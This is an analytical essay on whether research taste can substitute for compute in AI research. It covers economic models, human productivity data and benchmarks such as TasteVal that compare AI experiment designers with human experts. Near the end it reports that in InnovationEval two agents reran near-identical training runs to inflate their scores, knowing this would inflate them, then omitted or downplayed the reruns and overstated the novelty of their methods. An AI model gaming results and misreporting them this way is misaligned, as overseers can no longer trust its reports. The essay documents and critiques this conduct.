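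The bottom row shows why productivity estimates from one study can't be compared directly with estimates of compute saved from another. If a researcher makes progress 2.3 times as fast, an ordinary lab with today's labor and the same ρ and α would need about eight times the compute to match that speed, because extra chips without extra people also bring diminishing returns.

A lab with more skilled researchers needs fewer chips for any given result, but each extra chip is also more useful to it. In the example with a thousand times today's labor, a little more compute adds about 2.1 times as much progress at the skilled lab as at the ordinary one. With today's labor, it adds about 1.2 times as much. At that level of labor, further skill starts to reduce the value of extra compute only when T passes about 10, because labor is then the scarce input. A company with excellent research agents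 could therefore have good reason to buy more chips, so heavy spending on compute isn't evidence that skill matters little.

### How researchers acquire taste

So far we have taken researchers' T as given. Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI and the economics of research, asks where it comes from, and his answer puts him between the two camps. He treats research as exploration, a deliberate search for informative observations, and divides its output into three factors. Throughput is how many experiments researchers run and how fast. Modeling efficiency is how much general insight they draw from each result. Exploration quality is how well they choose experiments, which depends on careful planning and on taste, a learned feel for which experiments will be informative.

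Sourbut agrees that taste multiplies compute. Doubling compute allows twice as many experiments, and doubling taste makes researchers propose useful ones twice as often. But he thinks people acquire taste mainly by running experiments or watching others run them. Some general habits, such as open-mindedness and planning for surprises, carry over between fields. The rest is specific to a field, so experts who switch almost always need time to learn the new one. Taste also loses value over time, because people forget and because the field moves on to questions that their experience doesn't cover. A lab can't simply think harder instead, because he expects the returns to extra reasoning about experiment design to diminish steeply.

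A simple model shows what follows for a lab with fixed compute. Suppose that it runs n experiments a month, that each adds an amount e to its taste, and that a share d of its taste goes stale every month. Taste stops growing when gains and losses are equal, at

T = e × n ÷ d

With n fixed, the lab can improve its taste only by learning more from each experiment or learning things that stay useful for longer. If it lost half its compute, it would run half as many experiments and eventually have half the taste in choosing them, so it would make a quarter of the progress.

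Sourbut expects taste to go stale sooner in a fast-moving field. If d is proportional to the pace of progress, T × n, then n cancels out and taste grows only with the square root of e. An agent that learned four times as much from each experiment would end up with twice the taste. Smarter agents would still get more from the same chips, but they would use part of their advantage to keep up with the changes they caused.

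One possible reply comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argues that AI developers could train a system to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, large and small, far more than any person could study. Each result would show clearly whether the prediction was right. The system could then skip experiments whose results it can already predict and choose the most informative ones. Greenblatt thinks training very good research taste may be somewhat tricky but doesn't expect it to be that hard, and he has no firm view on how large the gain would be. Sourbut also accepts that AI systems have an advantage here, because copies can directly share what they observe.

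In the simple model, old records give the lab a large stock of taste at the start. This advantage fades as research moves on, because the records only cover methods and scales that people have already tried. The advantage from sharing results among copies should last longer. In a lab with hundreds of people, most see only a small part of the results, while every copy of a research agent could learn from all of them. This would permanently raise e and so allow more progress from fixed compute, but the lab would still need a steady supply of new experiments to keep its taste current.

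### The facts on which the views turn

Both sides accept that research needs experiments and that some researchers use them better than others. They disagree about how large the effect of skill is and how far it can go, which depends on a handful of facts:

- **How much T varies among people with the same compute, and how far AI can exceed the best of them.** Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that, at the limits of intelligence, choosing experiments better could be worth at least 1,000 times what the top humans achieve. They reason that returns show no sharp drop at the top of the human range. If the real limit is closer to 3, compute soon sets the pace again.
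- **Whether skill carries over to new problems.** An agent that excels on tasks with a clear score may do worse in open-ended research, and its taste may go stale quickly.
- **How small a run can be and still predict a large one.** This decides how many useful experiments a fixed budget can buy.
- **How many results researchers can foresee without a run.** Theory and past records would have to be reliable enough for a lab to act on them.
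- **Whether research that needs little compute leads to equally large gains.** The strongest-link argument fails if every such route eventually depends on large training runs.
- **Whether taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.** If it doesn't, skill still raises the yield of each H100 hour, but progress on fixed compute slows down.

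## How much human researchers differ in what they get from experiments

If experiment skill multiplies the value of compute, some people should already get much more than others from the same chips. Research output varies widely. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of several thousand chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². By this rule, now called Lotka's law, 61% of authors publish one paper and about 6% publish ten or more.

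In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis found similar inequality in many other fields. They collected 198 samples covering more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In 94% of the samples, a power law, in which a few people far outperform everyone else, fit better than a bell curve. Many other lopsided curves would also have fit better than a bell curve, so this doesn't establish the distribution's exact shape. The samples also count results such as publications and awards without adjusting for each person's resources.

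### Many small advantages multiplied

The physicist William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, counted publications and patents at several laboratories and found that output was roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, according to the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*. To explain this, he suggested in 1957 that a researcher has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper: think of a good problem, work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with revisions. The rate of publishing is proportional to the product of the probabilities of clearing each one.

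Someone who is 25% better at each of eight steps produces 1.25⁸, or about 6, times as much. Shockley's example was 50%, which gives almost 26 times as much.

Such people are more common if the abilities are correlated. Suppose being 25% better than the median at a step puts someone one standard deviation above it on a log scale. If the eight abilities are independent, hardly anyone is 25% better at all eight steps, but other combinations give the same product, so about one researcher in 430 reaches six times the median output. If each researcher is equally good at all eight, about one in six does.

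Most of Shockley's steps have little to do with experiments. The first is choosing a problem, and the last four concern writing and publishing. The other three are doing the work, recognizing a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. Being 25% better at each of those three multiplies output by only about 2 (1.25³), so in this model a sixfold gap in papers is compatible with a twofold gap in experiment skill. The gap in skill may be even smaller, since a reader's comment on the post points out that the ability to work on a problem includes getting the money for it.

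### Ability and luck in scientific careers

Luck alone can also make some researchers look exceptional. Suppose that 1,000 equally skilled researchers each run 20 experiments, and that every experiment has a 5% chance of a breakthrough. The average is one breakthrough each, but about 360 people get none and two or three get at least five. In another round of 20 experiments, those top scorers would average one breakthrough like everyone else, but someone who saw only the first totals might conclude that they were five times as good as their colleagues.

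Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, looked for differences that last, using the careers of 2,887 physicists. Once they allowed for changes in productivity, a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of publications, which looks like luck. But some physicists' papers did better than others' throughout their careers. The model that fits both findings is

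c = Q × p

Here c is the number of citations a paper gets in ten years. The luck term p varies from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone, while Q is specific to each scientist and stays constant. If one physicist has a Q of 2 and another has a Q of 6, the second physicist's papers get three times as many citations as equally lucky papers by the first. Q also predicts later recognition such as prizes.

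*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) reports that Q is itself lognormal, as expected if it came from several multiplied advantages. The model also works for careers in the arts. According to *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), a person has to do well consistently to have a high Q, so one big hit isn't enough.

This is good evidence that chance doesn't explain everything, but a stable difference between people could come from something other than ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites evidence that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. The simplest model of random copying can't reproduce the results of Sinatra and colleagues. But if scientists are more likely to copy references to well-known authors, fame would raise the citations of everything those authors publish, which would look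 the same as a high Q.

*Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) also warns against treating Q as a measure of ability. It cites a 2018 study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, who compared scientists who narrowly won a grant with others who narrowly missed it. The winners received more than twice as much subsequent funding, although reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally. A lasting advantage in resources can therefore begin mostly by chance.

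### The 6x and 3.7x estimates for AI research

Forecasters have mostly had to guess how much AI researchers differ. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, which forecasters often round to 6. This includes a factor of 3.25 for experiment selection, which covers thinking of experiments, prioritizing them and interpreting the results. If the factors multiply, coding and everything else account for the remaining factor of about 1.9.

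A real company already employs some of its best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it gets half of this benefit today. They put the gain from raising everyone to the level of the best at a factor of 2.5, the square root of 6.25, which is half of the gap on a multiplicative scale.

In the AI Futures Model, a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value per selected experiment as the median researcher. This ratio compares the taste of individual researchers, not whole companies. The top researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the model assumes that taste is lognormal. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5, and a researcher at the 90th percentile has about 1.7 times the median taste.

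| Figure | Comparison | Quantity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | Company of all-best staff against one of all-median staff | Pace of research | Median guess of eight people |
| 3.25 | The same, counting only experiment selection | Pace of research | Same survey |
| 2.5 | Company of all-best staff against a real company | Pace of research | Survey figure, adjusted by judgment |
| 3.7 | Researcher at the 99.9th percentile against the median | Value per experiment | Assumption in a model |

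The 3.25 and the 3.7 are similar but not independent, because the project had already estimated this ratio for its earlier forecast. The model's developers say that only some of its parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. They also have answers from 12 people about researchers at the median, the 90th percentile and the top. These roughly fit a lognormal curve, though 12 answers can't establish much.

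The two forecasts also differ in how much of the best people's skill they assume a company already uses. The AI Futures Model averages taste over all researchers, which gives an ordinary company a taste of about 1.09. Raising everyone to 3.7 would improve the company's taste 3.4-fold, more than the 2.5-fold gain that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from taste, coding and everything else together. The average probably understates the influence of top researchers, who often decide what many other people work on.

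These figures can be roughly converted into compute multipliers because Kokotajlo and Lifland also guess that a leading company with a tenth of its compute would progress 40% as fast. If each further tenfold cut slowed progress by the same proportion, a company with the best experiment selection could match the median one on about a nineteenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland got 40% by lowering the 60% from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, because frontier research depends more on compute. With 60%, the company would need about a two-hundredth of the compute.

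In his note for Forethought, Davidson takes the eight answers as a sign that smarter researchers have a very big effect, and so that compute limits AI research less than factory data suggest. Answers from eight friends of the forecasters are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Kokotajlo and Lifland's paraphrase of the question also doesn't specify that compute stays fixed, although the respondents probably assumed so. Some of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected only a small gain from better-designed and better-run experiments.

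### What star researchers have besides skill

Respondents to such surveys judge colleagues by the achievements they have seen, and a company has good reason to give its most successful researchers more chips. Suppose a star gets three times as much compute as a typical colleague and works on a problem that yields 1.5 times as many advances per good experiment. If the star is also 1.4 times as good at choosing experiments, they will produce 3 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 6.3 times as many advances. Attributing the whole difference to skill would overestimate the star's skill advantage by a factor of 4.5.

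Salaries are also a poor guide to how much researchers differ, although Kokotajlo and Lifland mention them among their reasons for thinking that researchers differ widely. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that annual pay ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoc to more than $30 million for a superstar. It attributes much of the gap to economist Sherwin Rosen's superstar effect. Small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly weaker people can't replace the best one. In Shockley's time, salaries understated the differences between researchers. He observed that the best researchers earned only 50 to 100% more than average while producing about ten times as much.

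Even a small advantage in skill can be valuable when compute is fixed. Epoch AI illustrates this with a hypothetical lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. The superstar is only 1.5 times as productive, but the lab has no spare compute to make up the difference, and hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all find the same two insights. The example assumes that these researchers think alike, and a more varied group might find the third insight between them.

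Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. When one of them changes jobs and quickly makes good choices, the new employer benefits partly from compute the old one paid for.

### Comparisons on equal compute

Separating skill from resources requires researchers to work on the same problem with the same hardware for the same time. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks from METR, comes close to these conditions. According to METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They made no measurable improvement on the starting solution in 18% of attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%.

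That is a wide spread for people with equal resources, but it's hard to say how much of it comes from skill at running experiments. Coding ability matters a lot in an eight-hour attempt, and the tasks may suit some specialists better than others. The 61 people made 71 attempts, so at most ten were repeats, too few to show whether the same people would do well again. If luck caused half of the variation in results on a log scale, someone who did four times as well as the typical expert would on average do only twice as well on the next attempt. The scores don't show how much more compute a weaker expert would have needed to catch up.

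Public contests such as the Modded NanoGPT speedrun fix the compute an entry may use but not the compute contestants spend finding it, and each record builds on earlier ones. Jaffe and Sherburn's test of 24 experts suits the question better because it limits the experiments themselves and gives everyone the same AI coder.

Anthropic's TASTE test also provides some evidence about researchers' judgment without any experiments. Another researcher had scored both proposals in 50 of the test's 92 pairs of safety proposals, and on those pairs researchers agreed 83% of the time about which was better. Research judgment is therefore not just personal preference, at least when people compare finished proposals. However, the test measures agreement with other researchers, so someone who correctly saw promise in an idea that everyone else disliked would score low.

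### Skill beyond the human range

Even a modest difference in how much progress researchers make with equal compute would be useful for forecasting. If the best researchers get twice as much progress as the median researcher from the same chips, then median practice achieves at most half of what is possible, and research agents that matched the best could make up some of the shortfall without new hardware. A company would gain less than twofold if its best people already direct much of the work.

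The human range is much weaker evidence about the limit. Researchers at leading AI companies passed similar hiring filters, learned from many of the same papers and have about the same number of hours in a day, so they could all perform at similar levels and still be far below what is possible. Alternatively, the best of them could already be near the limit, because some experiments have results that nobody can predict, however skilled. Kokotajlo and Lifland's observation that returns don't drop sharply among the best people is some evidence against the second possibility, but only for skill slightly above the human maximum.

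Extrapolation also magnifies any error in the human figures. On a lognormal curve, an AI system three times as far above the median as the 99.9th-percentile researcher would have a taste of 3.7³, or about 51. But if luck and resources account for half of the apparent human gap on a log scale, the top researcher's true advantage is a factor of 1.9, and the same extrapolation gives 7. The AI Futures Model lowers such values somewhat by assuming an upper limit on taste, but data on human researchers cannot show where that limit is.

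## Measured efficiency of AI and human experiment designers

TasteVal is the most direct measurement of experiment skill so far. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts the same research problems and experiment compute. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best human attempts, so it could reach the same scores with less than half the chip time.

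### How the test works

TasteVal has eight tasks, which include choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, modeling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and keep them secret, so no model can have seen the solutions in training. In the one example they published, which isn't part of the test, the researcher has to select 500 million tokens of text from an unfiltered pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, and a fixed script trains a small model on the selection. The score is the model's loss averaged equally across the languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to work out how often to repeat the Zulu text and how strictly to filter out spam and cookie notices.

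Jaffe and Sherburn call the person or model under test the Researcher. The Coder is the shared AI programmer, which is always Claude Opus 4.8. One monitoring model rejects experiment descriptions that would leave research decisions to the Coder, and another rejects reports in which the Coder suggests what to try next. The Researcher sees each solution's score on a validation set, but the final result comes from a separate test set whose scores stay hidden.

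Besides the 40-hour limit on chip time, each attempt has an overall limit of 120 hours. Only the chip time counts as experiment compute, so models can spend any amount of time reasoning within the 120 hours.

The experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand and didn't let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model made six attempts per task.

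Separating the Researcher from the Coder could have handicapped the models, which normally see their own code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 with a separate Coder, so the split made no clear difference.

### Calculating the compute multiplier

Each task's scores are rescaled so that a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the best expert's final solution gets 1. To compare a model's run with the expert's, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores and compare how much compute each run needed to reach it. They count the stronger run's hours only until it first reached that score, but count the weaker run's whole budget. The multiplier is the expert's hours divided by the model's.

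Suppose the expert finishes at 1.0 after 40 hours. If a model passes 1.0 after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model instead finishes its 40 hours at 0.7, a score the expert reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. A geometric mean combines the six attempts at each task and then the tasks, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

Counting the weaker run's whole budget can exaggerate small differences. Suppose a model and an expert each have 40 hours and both find their best solution at hour 25. If the model's solution is slightly better, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6. If it is slightly worse, the multiplier is 25 ÷ 40, or about 0.63. Averaging over many runs reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

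When a model beats the expert's best score, a direct comparison shows how soon it passed that score but not how far beyond it the model went. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with the best runs of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result to efficiency relative to the expert. If a new model is 1.2 times as efficient as those runs, and those runs are twice as efficient as the expert, the new model is rated 2.4 times as efficient as the expert. The conversion rate comes from other models that can be compared with both the expert and the Opus 5.0 runs, and it varies up to ninefold between tasks. The 2.3 for Opus 5.5 depends partly on this conversion.

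### The best model against the best experts

The table shows selected results. The final score is the average result after the full budget, scaled so that the best expert scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
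| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best human experts | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table with an interval entirely above 1. It refused to work on one task, but comparing everyone on the other seven gives almost the same figure, 2.25. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another.

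Jaffe and Sherburn treat the experts' results as fixed when they calculate the intervals, so the range from 1.15 to 4.37 also leaves out the chance that other experts would have done better. But the comparison is already demanding, since it sets a model's average attempt against the best of two or more people. The experts had to get used to an unfamiliar way of working. The monitor rejected 5.6 of their proposals per run, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, although rejected proposals used no chip time.

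Jaffe and Sherburn found a large variance in performance among the human experts, but there were on average three people per task, too few to tell how much of that variance was due to skill and how much to luck.

### Why multipliers grew much faster than scores

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8), and Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant change in that trend.

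These findings are compatible because extra compute brings diminishing returns. If each doubling of compute adds 0.05 to a score, a researcher who leads by just 0.06 is 1.2 doublings ahead, which is a compute multiplier of 2^1.2, or 2.3. In general, if each doubling adds b to the score, a lead of d gives a multiplier of 2^(d/b), so equal gains in score multiply compute efficiency by equal factors.

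The results in the table also suggest why the multiplier's growth sped up while the score trend didn't. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the final score rose by 0.48 and the multiplier doubled 3.2 times. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the score rose by 0.44 and the multiplier doubled 3.0 times. In both periods, the score rose by roughly 0.15 per doubling of the multiplier, but the first period lasted 30 months and the second at most ten.

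Exponential growth in scores produces this pattern, since each doubling is a larger absolute step than the one before. At the measured rate, a score of 0.22 rises by about 0.01 a month and a score of 1 by about 0.05 a month. If a 0.15 increase in score corresponds to one doubling of compute, the multiplier doubles every 14 months at the lower score and every 3 months at the higher one, very close to what Jaffe and Sherburn measured. Although this is a rough calculation from averages, it means that the change in December 2025 may not reflect any sudden advance in how models design experiments.

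So far, better experiment choice has reduced the compute needed for a given result much more than it has improved the final result at fixed compute. The multiplier of 2.3 means Opus 5.5 could match the experts' results with about 17 of the 40 hours. If it uses all 40, its improvement over the naive solution is only 1.14 times as large as the experts', with an interval of 1.01 to 1.31.

### The value of the last ten hours

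In the CES examples earlier, skill that multiplies compute also makes each extra chip more useful, as long as labor isn't scarce. TasteVal has some evidence of this within single runs. After hour 30, 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved the test score of their chosen solution, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's, even though Fable 5.1 usually started from a better solution, which should have been harder to improve. These percentages don't measure the size of the improvements, so they don't show how much progress the runs made in the last ten hours. Older models such as o1 often got stuck near their first working solution and spent the rest of the budget adjusting settings such as the learning rate.

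Jaffe and Sherburn also recalculated their results as if the runs had ended earlier. For any budget between 10 and 40 hours, the multiplier stays between 2.0 and 2.4 for Opus 5.5 and between 1.6 and 2.0 for Fable 5.1. A steady multiplier would be expected if skill multiplies compute. If the models' advantage were only a good first idea that saved a fixed number of hours, the multiplier should shrink as the budget grows. But these budgets cover only a fourfold range on a single chip, and leading labs use millions of H100 hours.

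The budget affects the trend more than it affects the ranking. The multiplier's doubling time since December 2025 is longer with shorter budgets, but it stays within the interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for budgets of 10 hours or more.

### More thinking between experiments

Research agents could also make up for scarce experiment compute by thinking more. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with Opus 5.0, whose multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. They then built a version that had to keep working during an experiment until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment had ended. This version often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, and searched the literature more widely.

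On six of the tasks, this version was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as ordinary Opus 5.0 at maximum reasoning, and its total cost was 53% higher. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect. The gain from the lowest to the highest ordinary setting is clearer evidence that thinking can replace some experiments.

An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282. The 40 H100 hours of experiments accounted for $100 of that, at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, and the language models, including the Coder and the monitors, accounted for the other $182. At this small scale, the thinking and coding cost nearly twice as much as the experiments, at least at the prices customers pay. A lab that has to run its agents and experiments on the same chips would need to count the computation used by both. In a project with 4,000 H100 hours of experiments, the same amount of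 thinking and coding would make up only about 2% of the cost.

A human attempt cost about $9,123, mostly in salary. For the same money, a lab could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times, so a comparison at equal cost would probably favor the model more. But most of those extra runs would need more chip time, which a lab with fixed experiment compute doesn't have.

### Predicting results before running experiments

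Greenblatt's idea of skipping experiments with predictable results depends on how well AI systems can predict those results. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from the main runs on four tasks. For each one, they gave a model the task, the experiment's description and the earlier scores from the same run, and had it predict the new validation score.

Errors here are relative to the typical change between consecutive scores earlier in the same run. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608. Because of seed noise, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. The best models have an error of about 0.41, about halfway between these two figures.

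The average error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. At that rate, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. Compute multipliers have grown much faster, so better score prediction probably isn't the main reason models have improved. It may still help in ways this test doesn't measure, such as when a model only needs to know which of two experiments will do better.

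The floor of 0.211 is also direct evidence that experiment skill has limits. About a third of the error from using the last score as the prediction comes from randomness that no researcher could have predicted. The true share is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder might implement the same description.

### What the models still do badly

The best human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so it was more likely to mistake noise for progress. This mistake may do less harm in these tasks, whose scoring is designed to have little noise, than in a real lab, where scaling up every lucky result would waste expensive runs.

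The models also stopped fewer experiments early than human experts, who canceled 5.4 per run, compared with 1.6 for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 for Fable 5.1. This is partly because people usually tested one change at a time, while Fable 5.1 combined several training runs in one experiment and so rarely dropped an idea partway through. Opus 5.5 reached its multiplier of 2.3 even though it stopped experiments early less often than people did. If models learned these human habits, they might get still more from the same compute.

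To see how original the models' ideas were, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 sort 540 final solutions from 18 models into four categories:

- **Tuned:** an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** a new combination of published methods.
- **Modified:** at least one published method with a structural change.
- **Invented:** at least one structural component that doesn't appear in the literature.

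No solution counted as Invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments, including failed ones, from the most efficient tenth of runs. Most solutions were Tuned in runs with a multiplier below 0.5 and Composed in runs above that level. The human experts' solutions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified, so the result doesn't show that people have an advantage at invention. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for an invention to produce a gain.

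### Whether this is only hill climbing

One objection to TasteVal is that it tests hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. Every task comes with a measure of success that is quick to calculate and closely matches the final test, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to work out what to measure. TasteVal measures only what *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* calls tactical taste, which is choosing how to pursue a goal, and not strategic taste, which is choosing the goal.

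Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. They attribute the models' progress mainly to shallow and moderate optimization and warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas. Their tasks are also less messy than frontier research, where experiments are much larger and agents have to coordinate with others.

They tested part of the objection with versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method and the validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, which means they kept 49% and 40% of their usual efficiency. With only four tasks, the intervals for both percentages extend past 100%, so neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the scoring method and would presumably have done worse without it too. The comparison therefore gives only a lower bound on how the models would do against people in the same situation.

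In almost every run, the models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and scores on that part often predicted the final score poorly. The newer model was better at deciding what to measure, which is part of research.

The models that do well are better at deciding what to try, even if what they try is a combination of known methods. Trial and error also doesn't explain the results, because every researcher had the same 40 hours and weak models could see the same scores they were trying to raise. GPT-4 proposed 85 experiments per run and made almost no progress, while Opus 5.5 proposed 24. Much real AI research also consists of using known methods to improve a known measure, such as a model's loss.

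The objection is therefore stronger as a limit on what the 2.3 figure applies to. The figure is little evidence of how well models choose problems, and they look weaker there. In Baig and colleagues' test of safety proposals, models did worse than experienced researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents' proposals matched the broad directions of later human research but fell far short on concrete approaches.

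### Putting the measured trend into forecasts

TasteVal also measures how fast experiment skill improves as AI systems become more capable, which forecasters previously had to guess. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the multipliers with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings for the AI Futures Model imply that research taste doubles about every 8 points.

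When they put their faster rate into the model, the chance that better taste alone makes progress faster and faster rises from 51% to 88%. The median date for artificial superintelligence moves from mid-2030 (2030.5) to late 2028 (2028.9), and the chance of it arriving before 2030 rises from 46% to 69%.

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive substitution, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that skill improves as fast in large parallel experiments as on one chip, and that abilities they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate. The measurement is too imprecise to rule out the old setting, since its interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling. Progress could also be faster if AI companies start training models specifically to design experiments, which they may not be doing yet.

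The substitution also treats doubling the compute multiplier as equivalent to doubling taste. In the AI Futures Model, taste multiplies the value of all experiments, but doubling compute allows nearly twice as many experiments only if coding labor is abundant. The substitution is therefore roughly correct once AI has automated coding, but overstates the effect of skill before then.

Jaffe and Sherburn applied their rate to a second model, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In that model, progress can sustain itself if each point on the capabilities index raises research effort by more than about 15%. The paper had estimated about 9%, without counting better experiment choice. If the productivity of experiment compute doubled every 4.6 points, it would rise by about 15% per point. That is enough to make progress self-sustaining in a fully automated lab for most of the paper's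 parameter range.

If a third of research spending still goes to people, however, progress can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute made up about two thirds of research spending at AI companies, which would put a lab above that threshold if most of the compute went to experiments. In this model, the measured gains in experiment skill are therefore not enough to drive an acceleration while people remain a large part of the cost.

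The AI Futures Project has since updated its forecasts from the August settings because of the estimated 1.7-fold speedup at Anthropic. In November, Lifland and colleagues selected the simulations that match this speedup. In the median simulation, AI systems in September 2026 have about the research taste of a median human researcher. On TasteVal, the best model of that period scores higher than the best experts. The results probably differ partly because the forecasters' measure of taste includes choosing research directions.

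## Whether the advantage holds when the goal is open-ended

TasteVal's participants start with a problem and a score to improve. Researchers at an AI company often have to choose the approach themselves and decide whether the results are good enough. A poor direction can waste all the compute used to pursue it, even if the individual experiments are careful.

*MLS-Bench*, a set of 140 tasks, comes closer to open-ended research than some other tests with a fixed score. In each task, an agent has to improve one part of a machine learning system and show that the gain carries over to other settings and scales. But the agent still starts with a target and a way to measure success. Two studies from 2026 left more of the research to the agents.

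### Searching for a new training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can invent a method as good as one that human researchers recently published. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new method for post-training, which improves a model after its main training. The method had to beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

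Each agent used thousands of dollars of GPU time, 75 times the chip hours of a TasteVal attempt. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains from violating the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%, and even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

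Both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise the score. If someone runs a useless method ten times and reports the best result, it will look on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, at ten times the compute. The best human experts in TasteVal also repeated runs, but to measure the noise. The transcripts show both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores, yet Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. A lab would have to check every such result before scaling it up, or risk using a much larger run on a method that only looked good because of noise.

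The agents had scores to improve, so the lack of a clear score doesn't explain this failure. They more likely failed because known methods weren't enough. In TasteVal, scores start from a deliberately naive solution, and a good combination of published methods can match the experts. In InnovationEval, the starting point was strong, so the agents needed something new. None of the TasteVal solutions contained a newly invented component either.

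However, the 15% is not a compute multiplier, because SDPO is a published success and most competent researchers would probably not find anything as good with 3,000 GPU-hours. To compare the agents' efficiency with people's, Epoch AI would need to give human experts the same task and the same chips.

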